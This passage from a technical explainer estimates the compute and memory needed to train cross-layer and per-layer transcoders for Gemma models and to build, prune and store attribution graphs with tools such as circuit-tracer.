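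Each dictionary also comes in a version for the chat-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues made these versions by finetuning the original dictionaries on conversations in which the Gemma models answered prompts from two public datasets. A team that already has a transcoder for a base model may therefore be able to avoid a full training run for a finetuned version of that model.

### How Google trained the CLTs

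McDougall and colleagues give no explicit reason for stopping at 1 billion parameters, but they write that multi-layer dictionaries still took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, even after they improved their software.

To reduce training time, Gemma Scope 2 started its multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. The single-layer dictionaries were trained with a Matryoshka loss, which pushes the first features of a dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary on their own. This made it possible to combine the first features from each layer. Simply joining them produced many duplicates, because dictionaries for different layers often represent the same concept.

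They solved this by going through the layers in order and, for each feature they selected, excluding the most similar features in later layers. They measured similarity by comparing the selected feature's decoder vector with the later features' encoder vectors. The combined dictionary still had too many active features, so they lowered its target L0 gradually over 50,000 training steps.

This probably saved much training. In a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values. But the saving depends on already having the single-layer dictionaries. A group that wants only a CLT would also have to count the compute needed to train them.

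It is less clear how much the sparse kernels helped. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues write that they typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and sparse kernels, then converted them to JumpReLU. But they add that they released only JumpReLU dictionaries and found no benefit in extending the kernels to JumpReLU at this scale. The roughly linear growth in FLOPs they report may therefore not apply to the released CLTs.

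### Published totals and missing numbers

McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters for the whole release, which includes the crosscoders and the SAEs for three points in every layer. They don't report the total compute.

The parameter total looks like a loose lower bound. By the parameter formula, the PLTs for the 27B model alone have about 1.5 trillion parameters, counting both dictionary sizes, both sparsity targets, the versions with and without skip connections, and the chat-tuned copies.

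The first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, required more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (Lieberum et al., *Gemma Scope*, 2024).

McDougall and colleagues also don't report the number of training tokens for Gemma Scope 2, so it is hard to estimate how much compute any one transcoder took. They say they largely kept the earlier training method, and the earlier SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. The amount of stored data is consistent with that range. Storing four 16-bit vectors per layer takes about 5 MB per token across the four larger models combined, so 110 petabytes would hold roughly 20 billion tokens, shared between the pretrained and chat-tuned versions.

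The CLTs may have needed fewer tokens because they started from trained features. They must have used at least about 200 million, since the 50,000 steps for lowering L0 used 4,096 tokens each.

### From the 1B model to the 27B model

The following estimates of the compute needed to train a CLT for the 27B model are calculated from Google's largest CLT, not taken from published figures. They use the same formulas as for Anthropic's Gemma estimates and assume dense training. Because the token count is unknown, they are given per billion training tokens.

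Gemma 3 1B has a width of 1,152. With 524,288 features in total, its largest CLT has

$$524{,}288 \times 1{,}152 \times \left(1 + \frac{27}{2}\right) \approx 8.8 \times 10^{9}$$

parameters. Training it takes 5.3 × 10^19 FLOPs per billion tokens, or about 29 H100-hours at half of peak speed.

Now suppose that a CLT for Gemma 3 27B had the same number of features in each layer. Over 62 layers, that makes 1.25 million features. The model's width is 5,376, so the CLT would have

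$$1.25 \times 10^{6} \times 5{,}376 \times \left(1 + \frac{63}{2}\right) \approx 2.18 \times 10^{11}$$

parameters. Each billion training tokens would take 1.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 730 H100-hours. That is 25 times as much as for the 1B model:

$$\frac{62}{26} \times \frac{32.5}{14.5} \times \frac{5{,}376}{1{,}152} \approx 2.4 \times 2.2 \times 4.7 \approx 25$$

Depth accounts for the first two factors. The larger model has 2.4 times as many layers, each with its own features, and each feature has 2.2 times as many encoder and decoder vectors on average. Together, these multiply the compute by 5.3. The third factor is width, which makes every vector 4.7 times as long and so contributes slightly less than depth.

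Training on 8 billion tokens would take about 230 H100-hours for the smaller CLT and about 5,800 for the larger. Training on the minimum of 200 million tokens would take about 6 and 150 H100-hours, respectively. Real runs could take several times as long, as CLT-Forge's did.

The increase is roughly in line with the size of the models, since the 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model. But this is partly because the larger CLT would have a smaller dictionary relative to its model's width, with fewer than 4 features per layer for every unit of width, compared with 17.5 for the 1B model's CLT. Keeping the ratio at 17.5 would take 5.8 million features and about 1 trillion parameters. Each billion tokens would then take about 3,400 H100-hours, 116 times as many as for the 1B model.

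### A CLT and PLTs for the 27B model

The same arithmetic shows what Google gained by training PLTs for the 27B model instead. The memory figures assume 16 bytes per parameter and exclude activations.

| | Hypothetical CLT | PLTs, narrow | PLTs, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | About 20,000 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Features in total | 1.25 million | 1.02 million | 16.3 million |
| Parameters | 218 billion | 10.9 billion | 175 billion |
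| H100-hours per billion tokens | 730 | 36 | 580 |
| Memory needed at one time | 3.5 TB | 2.8 GB | 45 GB |

For the same number of features, the CLT would take about 16 times as much compute as the PLTs, compared with only about 7 times on the 1B model. The wide PLTs have 13 times as many features as the hypothetical CLT and still take less compute to train on the same number of tokens.

Compute alone doesn't seem to explain why Google didn't train a CLT for the 27B model. For the pretrained version, it trained four sets of wide PLTs and four sets of narrow ones. If each were trained on the same number of tokens, the hypothetical CLT would add only about 30% to the compute for those eight sets.

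Memory may have been a bigger obstacle. Even a wide PLT for a single layer would fit on one H100, but the CLT's layers have to train together, which would take at least 44 H100s, not counting memory for activations.

If sparse kernels eliminated the decoder's FLOPs, the remaining encoder compute would be only about 22 H100-hours per billion tokens, but the CLT would still take up 3.5 TB.

### How the CLTs and PLTs compare in quality

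McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs from the two kinds of transcoder and generally found, as Anthropic had, that CLTs gave graphs with fewer nodes and edges. They illustrated this with the chat-tuned 1B model and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model should complete the abbreviation. They ranked each graph's features by influence on the output and plotted the share of the total influence that the top features accounted for. For any number of top features, the share was larger with the CLT.

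This is useful evidence that CLT graphs are easier to read, but like the replacement score, it is of little help in judging whether they are more faithful. The published example also covers only one prompt on a 1B model, so it can't show how much a CLT would help on a 62-layer model.

In both designs, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error at a given L0 and concentrated more of the influence in the top features. This fits the joint study's results on Llama 3.2 1B better than its results on GPT-2, although the two studies used different measures.

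*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends PLTs with skip connections for attribution graphs, despite the CLTs' advantage. It also suggests that users consider 16,384 features per layer instead of 262,144. The wider PLTs allow a richer analysis but can make circuit work on the larger models very compute-intensive. Software support is another reason to use PLTs. Hanna and colleagues' list of the transcoders that circuit-tracer supports includes PLTs for Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B, but no Gemma 3 CLT.

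PLTs also let researchers study mechanisms that are weak or absent in the smallest models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used the narrow PLTs to trace how Gemma 3 handles an AI agent's memory. The researchers compared the effect of ablating the features they found with that of ablating random features in the same layers. In the 1B model, the gap was only 0.06 for features that write to memory and 0.05 for features that read from it, compared with 0.29 and 0.33 in the 4B model. Even a CLT that produced good graphs of the 1B model would therefore have been little use for studying those two operations.

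## Tracing one prompt: backward passes, pruning and the effect of prompt length

Groups that download ready-made transcoders such as Gemma Scope 2 use most of their compute for tracing. Anthropic's tracing algorithm runs one backward pass for every active feature in the prompt. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass through it also takes longer, so the compute for a full graph grows with the square of the prompt's length.

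### Computing the edges

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in four steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. They apply the transcoder to the saved inputs. This gives the active features at each position, and the gap between the reconstructed and true MLP outputs gives the error nodes.
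3. They choose the output nodes, which are the most likely next tokens. They take enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and usually need fewer than three.
4. For every output node and every active feature, they run a backward pass that calculates all the edges into that node.

Nearly all the compute goes into step 4, which takes a whole backward pass for each active feature, and there may be a hundred active features per token. Step 2 takes much less, even though the encoders compute an activation for every feature in the dictionary. For a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, this takes about 9 billion FLOPs per token, or roughly two forward passes of the model. Tracing compute therefore depends heavily on L0 and hardly at all on dictionary size.

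The edge from a source feature *s* in layer $\ell_s$ to a target feature *t* in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, the order of the calculation. $W_{enc,t}$ is the target's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that activates the target. The Jacobian $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries this vector back from the target's layer and position to the source's position at layer $\ell$. The source writes the vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and the dot product of this vector with the carried-back vector measures their alignment. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads the stream, and $a_s$ is the source's activation.

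Suppose a source in layer 3 has an activation of 4, and the target is in layer 6. If the dot products for layers 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, they sum to 0.5, and the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The Jacobian covers every route information can take from source to target without passing through another feature. At each layer, the information can stay at its position in the residual stream or move to another position through an attention head, so the number of routes is enormous. A backward pass doesn't need to list them because it works back one layer at a time, adding up everything that arrives at each position.

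One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. A forward pass would instead give all the edges out of one source, but this method would need more passes, because tokens and error nodes are sources but not targets. In a 26-layer model with an L0 of 100, each token adds 100 targets and 127 sources.

After each pass, the software takes the dot products with the decoder vectors. For a CLT on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 100, these dot products add less than 0.2% to the FLOPs of a full backward pass. The decoder vectors of the active features use about 6 MB of memory per token at 16-bit precision.

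*One Nonlinearity Left* confirms, on a toy CLT with 8 layers of 96 features, that the edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. The largest discrepancy was about 10^-15, which is rounding error.

The sum is exact only for the prompt's original activations. When the blogger suppressed a feature in the first layer, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.997 one layer later but only 0.48 six layers later. Most of the error came from other features crossing their thresholds, and the frozen normalisation factors contributed little. The toy model has no attention, so errors in a real model may have a different mix of causes.

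### Growth with the length of the prompt

Let *n* be the number of tokens in the prompt and *P* the number of parameters in the language model. The graph has about $n \cdot L_0$ feature nodes, and each needs a backward pass. A pass takes about $2Pn$ FLOPs, half as many as in training, because tracing needs no gradients for the weights. A full graph therefore takes up to about

$$C \approx n L_0 \times 2 P n = 2\, P\, L_0\, n^2 \ \text{FLOPs}$$

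Ameisen and colleagues describe the compute as linear in the number of active features. This is consistent with the formula, because the second factor of *n* comes from the length of each pass.

The edges also take up memory. A matrix with a row and a column for every feature node has $(n L_0)^2$ entries, so it grows with the square of both the prompt length and $L_0$.

The table gives results for a model with 2 billion parameters and a CLT with an L0 of 100, close to the L0 of 88 in Anthropic's largest 18-layer CLT. The times assume an H100 running at half its peak speed, and the matrix uses 4 bytes per entry.

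| | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| FLOPs for a full graph | 1 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Time on one H100 | 2 seconds | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Edge matrix | 0.1 GB | 40 GB | 4 TB |

Tracing a short prompt takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a CLT. Anthropic estimates that training one on Gemma 2 2B takes 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs. That is enough compute for about 380,000 full graphs of 50 tokens, but only 950 of 1,000 tokens or nine of 10,000 tokens. At about 31,000 tokens, a single full graph would take as much compute as training the CLT.

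As prompts get longer, memory becomes a problem before time does. At about 1,400 tokens, the edge matrix alone would fill an H100's 80 GB, while the backward passes would still take less than half an hour.

A larger model or a less sparse transcoder makes both problems worse. The less sparse PLTs for Gemma 3 27B have a total L0 of about 6,200. By the formula, a full graph of a 50-token prompt would take 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, or about 28 minutes on one H100, and its edge matrix would take up 384 GB. A graph of a 1,000-token prompt would take about 190 H100-hours, nearly as many as Anthropic estimates for training the whole CLT on Gemma 2 2B. The sparser PLTs for Gemma 3 27B, with a total L0 of about 620, would cut the compute by a factor of 10 and the matrix by a factor of 100. This is a good reason to choose a sparser transcoder for tracing many prompts, even if it reconstructs the MLP outputs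 less well.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula counts a full pass through the model for every target, but software can skip part of each pass. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so a target halfway through the prompt and halfway up the model needs only the first half of the positions and the lower half of the layers. If the features are spread evenly, the average pass shrinks to about a quarter of a full one. For the same reason, only about a quarter of the entries in the edge matrix can be nonzero, which leaves about 6 million possible edges for a 50-token prompt.

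The backward pass can also skip the MLPs, because freezing their outputs blocks the gradient there. The gradient then flows only through the residual stream and the parts of attention that carry information. Those parts of attention hold about 9% of Gemma 2 2B's non-embedding parameters. Combined with the factor of four, this could cut the arithmetic for a short prompt about 40-fold.

The parameter count doesn't include the computation attention uses to mix information between positions. This computation grows, per token, with the number of earlier tokens. If every layer of a model with Gemma 2 2B's dimensions could attend to the whole prompt, the mixing would take more FLOPs than the remaining weights on prompts longer than about 7,000 tokens. Beyond that point, the compute for a full graph would grow with the cube of the prompt length.

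Software may also run far below half of peak speed, especially on short prompts. For a model with 2 billion parameters, a full pass over 50 tokens needs only 0.4 milliseconds of arithmetic on an H100, but reading the weights from memory takes about 1.2 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by processing many targets in one batch and reading the weights once for all of them.

The gap between FLOPs and real running time may explain why Ameisen and colleagues found that evaluating graphs for more than 260 passages would take too much compute. According to the table, 260 graphs of 50 tokens would take less than 9 minutes for a model with 2 billion parameters. Making them for four sizes of CLT, four sizes of PLT and a baseline built from neurons would still take less than an hour and a half in total. The paper doesn't give running times, and the size of its 18-layer model isn't public.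 But either the real graphs probably took much longer than the formula predicts, or the neuron baseline had many more nodes.

The estimate is for a single graph, but a researcher may want to trace every token in a long reply. Full graphs of the same text share most of their edges, because the edges into a feature depend only on the text up to that feature's position. Once the software has computed the full graph for the last token, it can reuse those edges in the graphs for earlier tokens. Each earlier token then needs backward passes only for its own output nodes, so tracing every token in full need not take much more compute than tracing the last one.

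### Pruning

A full graph is far too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. They measure a node's importance by its influence, which counts paths of every length from that node to the output.

In a small invented graph for the Dallas prompt, the output "Austin" receives +5 from a Texas feature, +2 from a Dallas feature, −2 from a feature that suppresses "Austin", and +1 from an error node. The Texas feature receives +2 from the Dallas feature, −2 from the error node and +1 from the token "Dallas". The Dallas feature and the suppressing feature receive input only from the token.

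The first step is to convert each node's incoming edges to shares of its total input, ignoring their signs, as for the replacement score. "Austin" then gets 0.5 of its input from the Texas feature, 0.2 each from the Dallas feature and the suppressing feature, and 0.1 from the error node. The Texas feature gets 0.4 from the Dallas feature, 0.4 from the error node and 0.2 from the token.

These shares form a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. *A* contains the direct effects, $A^2$ the effects along paths of two edges, $A^3$ those along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

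$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The Dallas feature, for instance, has a direct influence of 0.2 on "Austin" and another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through the Texas feature, which makes 0.4. If a graph has several output nodes, the method averages the influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Running share of the total |
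|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | 0.7 | 33% |
| Texas feature | 0.5 | 57% |
| Dallas feature | 0.4 | 76% |
| Error node | 0.3 | 90% |
| Suppressing feature | 0.2 | 100% |

By default, Anthropic keeps the most influential nodes as long as their combined share of the total influence stays within 80%. In this example, that leaves the token, the Texas feature and the Dallas feature, along with the output.

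The second step prunes edges. The method recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and multiplies each edge's share by the influence of its target. It then keeps the strongest edges that together account for 98% of the total. In this example, it keeps all five remaining edges because even the weakest contributes about 10%. In a real graph, most edges are so weak that this step removes many of them.

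Pruned nodes count as errors afterwards, so pruning lowers the graph's scores. In the example, the replacement score drops from 0.7 to 0.5 because pruning removes the path through the suppressing feature. The pruned graph also no longer shows that anything suppressed "Austin".

With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on prompt length. If the edges were spread evenly, removing 90% of the nodes would by itself remove about 99% of the edges, a factor of 100, so pruning the edges separately seems to contribute only another factor of 5 or so.

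They also show how the node threshold affects one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an invented organisation's acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The returns from keeping more nodes diminish quickly. Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to the completeness score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the 80% node threshold but lowered the edge threshold to 95%.

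Pruning by influence works only if the features with high influence also matter in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time, a feature's influence predicted the change in the model's output probabilities better than the strength of its direct edge to the output. The feature's activation was the weakest predictor of the three. But influence doesn't take sign into account, so a feature can rank highly even if its positive and negative effects on the output cancel out.

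Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For short prompts, reading the graph can take a person longer than computing it takes a machine. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites a Neuronpedia podcast's estimate that an experienced researcher spends about two hours per prompt.

### The compute for pruning itself

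Pruning requires the influence of every node, which Anthropic's published pseudocode computes by inverting the matrix $I - A$. For a graph with *N* nodes, a dense inversion takes about $2N^3$ FLOPs. This is trivial for 5,000 nodes, but 100,000 nodes, as in a 1,000-token prompt with an L0 of 100, take 2 × 10^15 FLOPs. A million nodes take 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, or more than an H100-hour.

The inverse contains the influence of every node on every other node, but pruning needs only the influence on the outputs. Software can calculate that influence by starting with the probabilities of the output nodes and multiplying repeatedly by *A*. The first multiplication gives the influence along direct edges, the second along paths of two edges, and so on. Adding the results gives the total influence.

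This process ends after a limited number of steps because every edge runs from a lower layer to a higher one. The longest path starts at a token, passes through one feature in each layer and ends at an output, so it has *L* + 1 edges, and all higher powers of *A* are zero. *One Nonlinearity Left* tested this on a toy graph with 306 active features in 8 layers and found that the powers of *A* became zero after the expected number of steps.

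A 26-layer model therefore needs at most 27 multiplications, each of which takes about $2N^2$ FLOPs. For 100,000 nodes, the total is 5 × 10^11 FLOPs, almost 4,000 times fewer than for the inversion. Both methods give exact results. But the faster method still needs the edge matrix, which takes up 40 GB at this size, and all the backward passes that produce it.

### Tracing only the most influential nodes

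If pruning removes nine out of ten nodes, most of the backward passes were for nodes that are not in the final graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph adaptively. They first trace the output nodes to estimate each feature's influence. Then they trace the features with the highest estimates, use the new edges to update the estimates, and repeat until they have traced a chosen number of nodes.

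In the Dallas example, the first pass gives the Texas feature an influence of 0.5 and the Dallas and suppressing features 0.2 each. Tracing the Texas feature raises the Dallas feature's influence to 0.4, so the software traces the Dallas feature next. If it then stops, it has made three passes instead of four and found the same three nodes that pruning kept.

With a limit of *K* nodes, the compute is about $2PnK$ FLOPs, which grows linearly with prompt length. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether Qwen3 models choose words in advance, traced at most the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. For the model with 2 billion parameters and an L0 of 100, this limit would have no effect on prompts of up to 75 tokens. It would reduce the compute time on an H100 from 13 minutes to one minute at 1,000 tokens, and from 22 hours to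 10 minutes at 10,000 tokens.

The saving in memory depends on which edges the software stores. Storing all edges into 7,500 traced features, including those from tokens and error nodes, would take about 4 GB at 1,000 tokens and 40 GB at 10,000. Storing only the edges among the traced features would take about 0.2 GB at any prompt length. A study with many prompts still produces a lot of data, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* recommends 3 TB of disk space for its models, transcoders and circuits.

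The adaptive method can miss important features. An untraced node has no known inputs, so any feature that affects the output only through untraced nodes has an estimated influence of zero. A thousand features that feed the output directly, each with an influence of 0.0005, together account for half of its input, but each may rank too low in the queue to be traced. Tracing many features per round makes the problem slightly worse, because the software updates its estimates less often.

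This risk grows with prompt length. A limit of 7,500 covers 7.5% of the features at 1,000 tokens and less than 1% at 10,000. That may be enough if the output depends on a few passages, as when the model looks up a name mentioned much earlier, but may not be if the output depends a little on almost everything, as a summary might. If a researcher has to raise *K* in proportion to prompt length to get a useful graph, compute again grows quadratically.

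Untraced nodes count as errors, so a partial graph's replacement score can only be lower than the full graph's. A researcher who gets a low score can trace more nodes and see whether the score rises. If it stops rising, the remaining errors probably come from the transcoder.

### Adding attention to the graph

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended Anthropic's method to explain why a model attends to one token rather than another, which graphs with frozen attention leave out.

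An attention head decides how much one position takes from another by computing a score from the residual streams at both. The position that receives information is the query, and the position it comes from is the key. Ignoring normalisation, the score is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and the key, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, with one from the query and one from the key. The term for features *i* and *j* is

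$$a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

where *a* is a feature's activation and *v* its vector in the residual stream. There are also terms for a constant bias and for the part of each stream that the features fail to reconstruct.

Storing the terms and finding the few that matter is harder than calculating them. With 100 active features at each position, plus the bias and the error, one head has about 10,000 terms for one pair of positions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions, and a model with 26 layers of 8 heads has 208 heads. The total is about 10^12 terms, or 4 TB at 4 bytes each. Calculating them would take little compute, about 5 × 10^14 FLOPs for heads of Gemma 2 2B's size, or one second on an H100.

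Kamath and colleagues avoid most of this by looking only at the heads that carry an edge they want to explain. For each such head, they rank the terms for the two positions by size. Ten heads would give about 100,000 terms, which is easy to handle.

To do this, they need to know which heads carry each edge, which an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show. A backward pass adds up all the routes between two features without recording each one. To separate them, software would have to consider every sequence of heads. At each layer, the information can go through one of 8 heads or stay in the residual stream, so two features ten layers apart have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, not counting the positions in between. CLTs have the same problem.

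The solution is to add features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer of attention. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

- They replaced each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, an attention counterpart of the MLP transcoder. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that each of its features has its own fixed combination of the layer's attention heads.
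- They trained SAEs on the output of every attention layer and added their features to the transcoder graph.
- They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers.

They settled on the residual-stream SAEs, because errors built up over the layers in the other two designs until error nodes dominated the graphs. An edge between SAE features in neighbouring layers has one part that goes through attention, one through the MLP and one straight along the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads in that layer, and head *h* contributes

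$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The head reads information from the source's position with the matrix $V_h$ and writes it to the target's position with the matrix $O_h$. The last factor is how strongly the head attends from the target's position $p_t$ to the source's position $p_s$. A head therefore contributes a lot only if it attends to the source and also turns the source's vector into one similar to the target's.

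This choice gives up an important advantage of transcoders. The edges now pass through the original nonlinear MLPs, so an edge may describe only how the model responds to very small changes on that prompt.

Kamath and colleagues don't report how much compute the method takes, so this comparison with a CLT is rough. Training an SAE for every layer takes about as much compute as training PLTs with the same number of features, since both have one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature. For tracing, suppose 100 SAE features are active in each of 26 layers. The graph then has 26 times as many nodes as one from a CLT with an L0 of 100, but each backward pass covers only one layer instead of up to 26. By the simple formula, the total compute is about the same. The edges would take up about 25 times as much memory, because each of the 25 pairs of neighbouring layers needs a matrix as large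 as the CLT graph's entire matrix.

The extra information helped with the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, which the earlier graph had left unexplained. The new method found heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. They couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

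In another example, Haiku had to say either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. The features on the word "banana" that led to "Yes" and to "No" were similar. The main difference was in which attention heads carried their information, and an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show that.

The method still explains only the score for one pair of positions at a time. A head's attention also depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other positions, and researchers must look for those competing effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues call the approach "somewhat brute force".

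Another way to reduce the work is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, point out that dozens of heads can contribute to one edge, so explaining attention takes a lot of work. They finetuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to use as few connections between tokens as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo 0.44%. In an attribution study with CLTs, the sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs. However, the finetuning itself takes compute, and the graphs describe the finetuned model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

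*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a more recent paper from ICML 2026, presents ACC++, a method that looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ extracts a circuit from a single forward pass, without a trained transcoder or thousands of backward passes. However, it explains the model in terms of heads and signals, so it doesn't provide the dictionary of features that researchers use to read an attribution graph.

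## circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia: what a graph takes on one GPU

Researchers outside Anthropic can build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that implements Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm and runs on a single GPU. Anthropic announced the library in May 2025. Participants in its Fellows program led the project, in collaboration with Decode. Hanna and colleagues reported in November 2025 that circuit-tracer can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion.

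The published descriptions of circuit-tracer give memory requirements but no running times, so any estimate of speed has to rely on the FLOP formulas and a few remarks about Neuronpedia, which runs the library as a web service.

### Keeping the decoders on disk

To trace a prompt, a GPU has to hold the language model, the transcoder and working space for the backward passes. The transcoder is often the largest of these. The table shows how much memory the weights would take at 16-bit precision, calculated from the dimensions of models and transcoders that circuit-tracer supports.

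| | Language model | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PLTs with 426,000 features | 5.2 GB | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT with 426,000 features | 5.2 GB | 2.0 GB | 27 GB |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT with 2.5 million features | 5.2 GB | 12 GB | 159 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, narrow PLTs | 54 GB | 11 GB | 11 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B, wide PLTs | 54 GB | 175 GB | 175 GB |

The PLTs for Gemma 2 2B fit on a 15 GB GPU together with the model, but the decoders alone of a CLT with the same number of features take up 27 GB. The larger CLT would fill more than two H100s.

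But tracing needs decoder vectors only for the active features, which are a tiny part of the dictionary. With 100 active features per token, a 50-token prompt has at most 5,000 distinct active features, or 0.2% of the features in the larger CLT.

circuit-tracer therefore leaves the decoders on disk by default and loads them onto the GPU only when it needs them. This requires weights in the SafeTensors format, which lets software read part of a file without loading the rest. Hanna and colleagues write that the model and its transcoders together then need about as much memory as the model alone.

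Going by the sizes in the table, that is roughly true of the smaller CLT but not of the larger one, whose encoders are more than twice the size of the model. Together they would take up 17 GB, too much for a 15 GB GPU. The documentation for version 0.5.0, a package built from a fork of Hanna and colleagues' code, also describes an option to load the encoders only when needed. The software can then process one layer at a time, holding about 0.5 GB of this CLT's encoders instead of 12 GB.

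### What offloading costs in time

Hanna and colleagues don't compare running times with and without offloading, but the amount of data read gives a rough estimate of the difference. A fast solid-state drive reads about 5 GB per second. For a 50-token prompt, the decoder vectors of the larger CLT's active features take up about 0.3 GB, so reading them takes less than a tenth of a second, or somewhat longer if they are scattered over the disk. Reading all the decoders would take about 32 seconds.

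Offloading the encoders takes more time, because the software has to read all of them for every prompt to find the active features. That would add 2 to 3 seconds for the larger Gemma 2 CLT and 35 seconds for the wide PLTs on Gemma 3 27B. With a cloud disk a tenth as fast, it would add almost six minutes for those PLTs.

This may be one reason *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests the narrower transcoders for circuit work. The wide PLTs shouldn't need many more backward passes than the narrow ones with the same sparsity target, but their encoders need 16 times as much memory, or 16 times as much reading from disk.

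A separate setting, off by default in the command-line tool, moves other weights to CPU memory or disk during tracing. In principle it can free a lot of GPU memory, because the backward passes never use the MLP weights, which take up about 3.3 GB of Gemma 2 2B's 5.2 GB.

### Batches, node caps and output tokens

The library runs backward passes in batches (256 targets by default), so the GPU doesn't have to reread the model's weights for every target.

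Larger batches need more working memory. For 256 targets, a 64-token prompt and Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304, the gradients at a single layer take up

$$256 \times 64 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \ \text{bytes} \approx 75 \ \text{MB}$$

At 1,000 tokens, the gradients for one layer take up 1.2 GB, and the software may have to keep gradients for several layers at once. A user with a long prompt can choose a smaller batch, which saves memory but uses the GPU less efficiently. That is partly why Hanna and colleagues say that more GPU memory generally makes tracing faster.

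By default, the library traces at most 7,500 feature nodes, the same limit as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A graph at this limit takes 30 batches.

The share of active features that the limit cuts off depends on the transcoder. A transcoder with an L0 of 100 has about 6,400 active features on a 64-token prompt, so the library can trace all of them. The sparser PLTs for Gemma 3 27B have a total L0 of about 620 and reach the limit after 12 tokens. On a 64-token prompt, the library would trace about a fifth of their active features. The less sparse set has a total L0 of about 6,200, so the library would trace only about 2% of its active features on that prompt. A user would have to raise the limit considerably or accept a graph of only the features with the highest estimated influence.

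The limit also doesn't apply to error nodes. A graph for Gemma 2 2B has one error node for each of the model's 26 layers at every token position. A 1,000-token prompt therefore has 26,000 error nodes, more than three times the number of traced features. A square matrix over all nodes would take 4.8 GB at 1,000 tokens and about 300 GB at 10,000. Most of it would be empty, because error nodes and tokens have no incoming edges. Storing rows only for features and outputs would reduce the 300 GB to about 8 GB.

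Following Anthropic's rule, circuit-tracer traces at most ten output tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so tracing all of them would take about 34 times as many backward passes as tracing the 7,500 features. With the limit, the outputs account for almost none of the compute. Users can also trace a function of several outputs, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, which takes only one backward pass for the output side.

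### Which GPU, and how long

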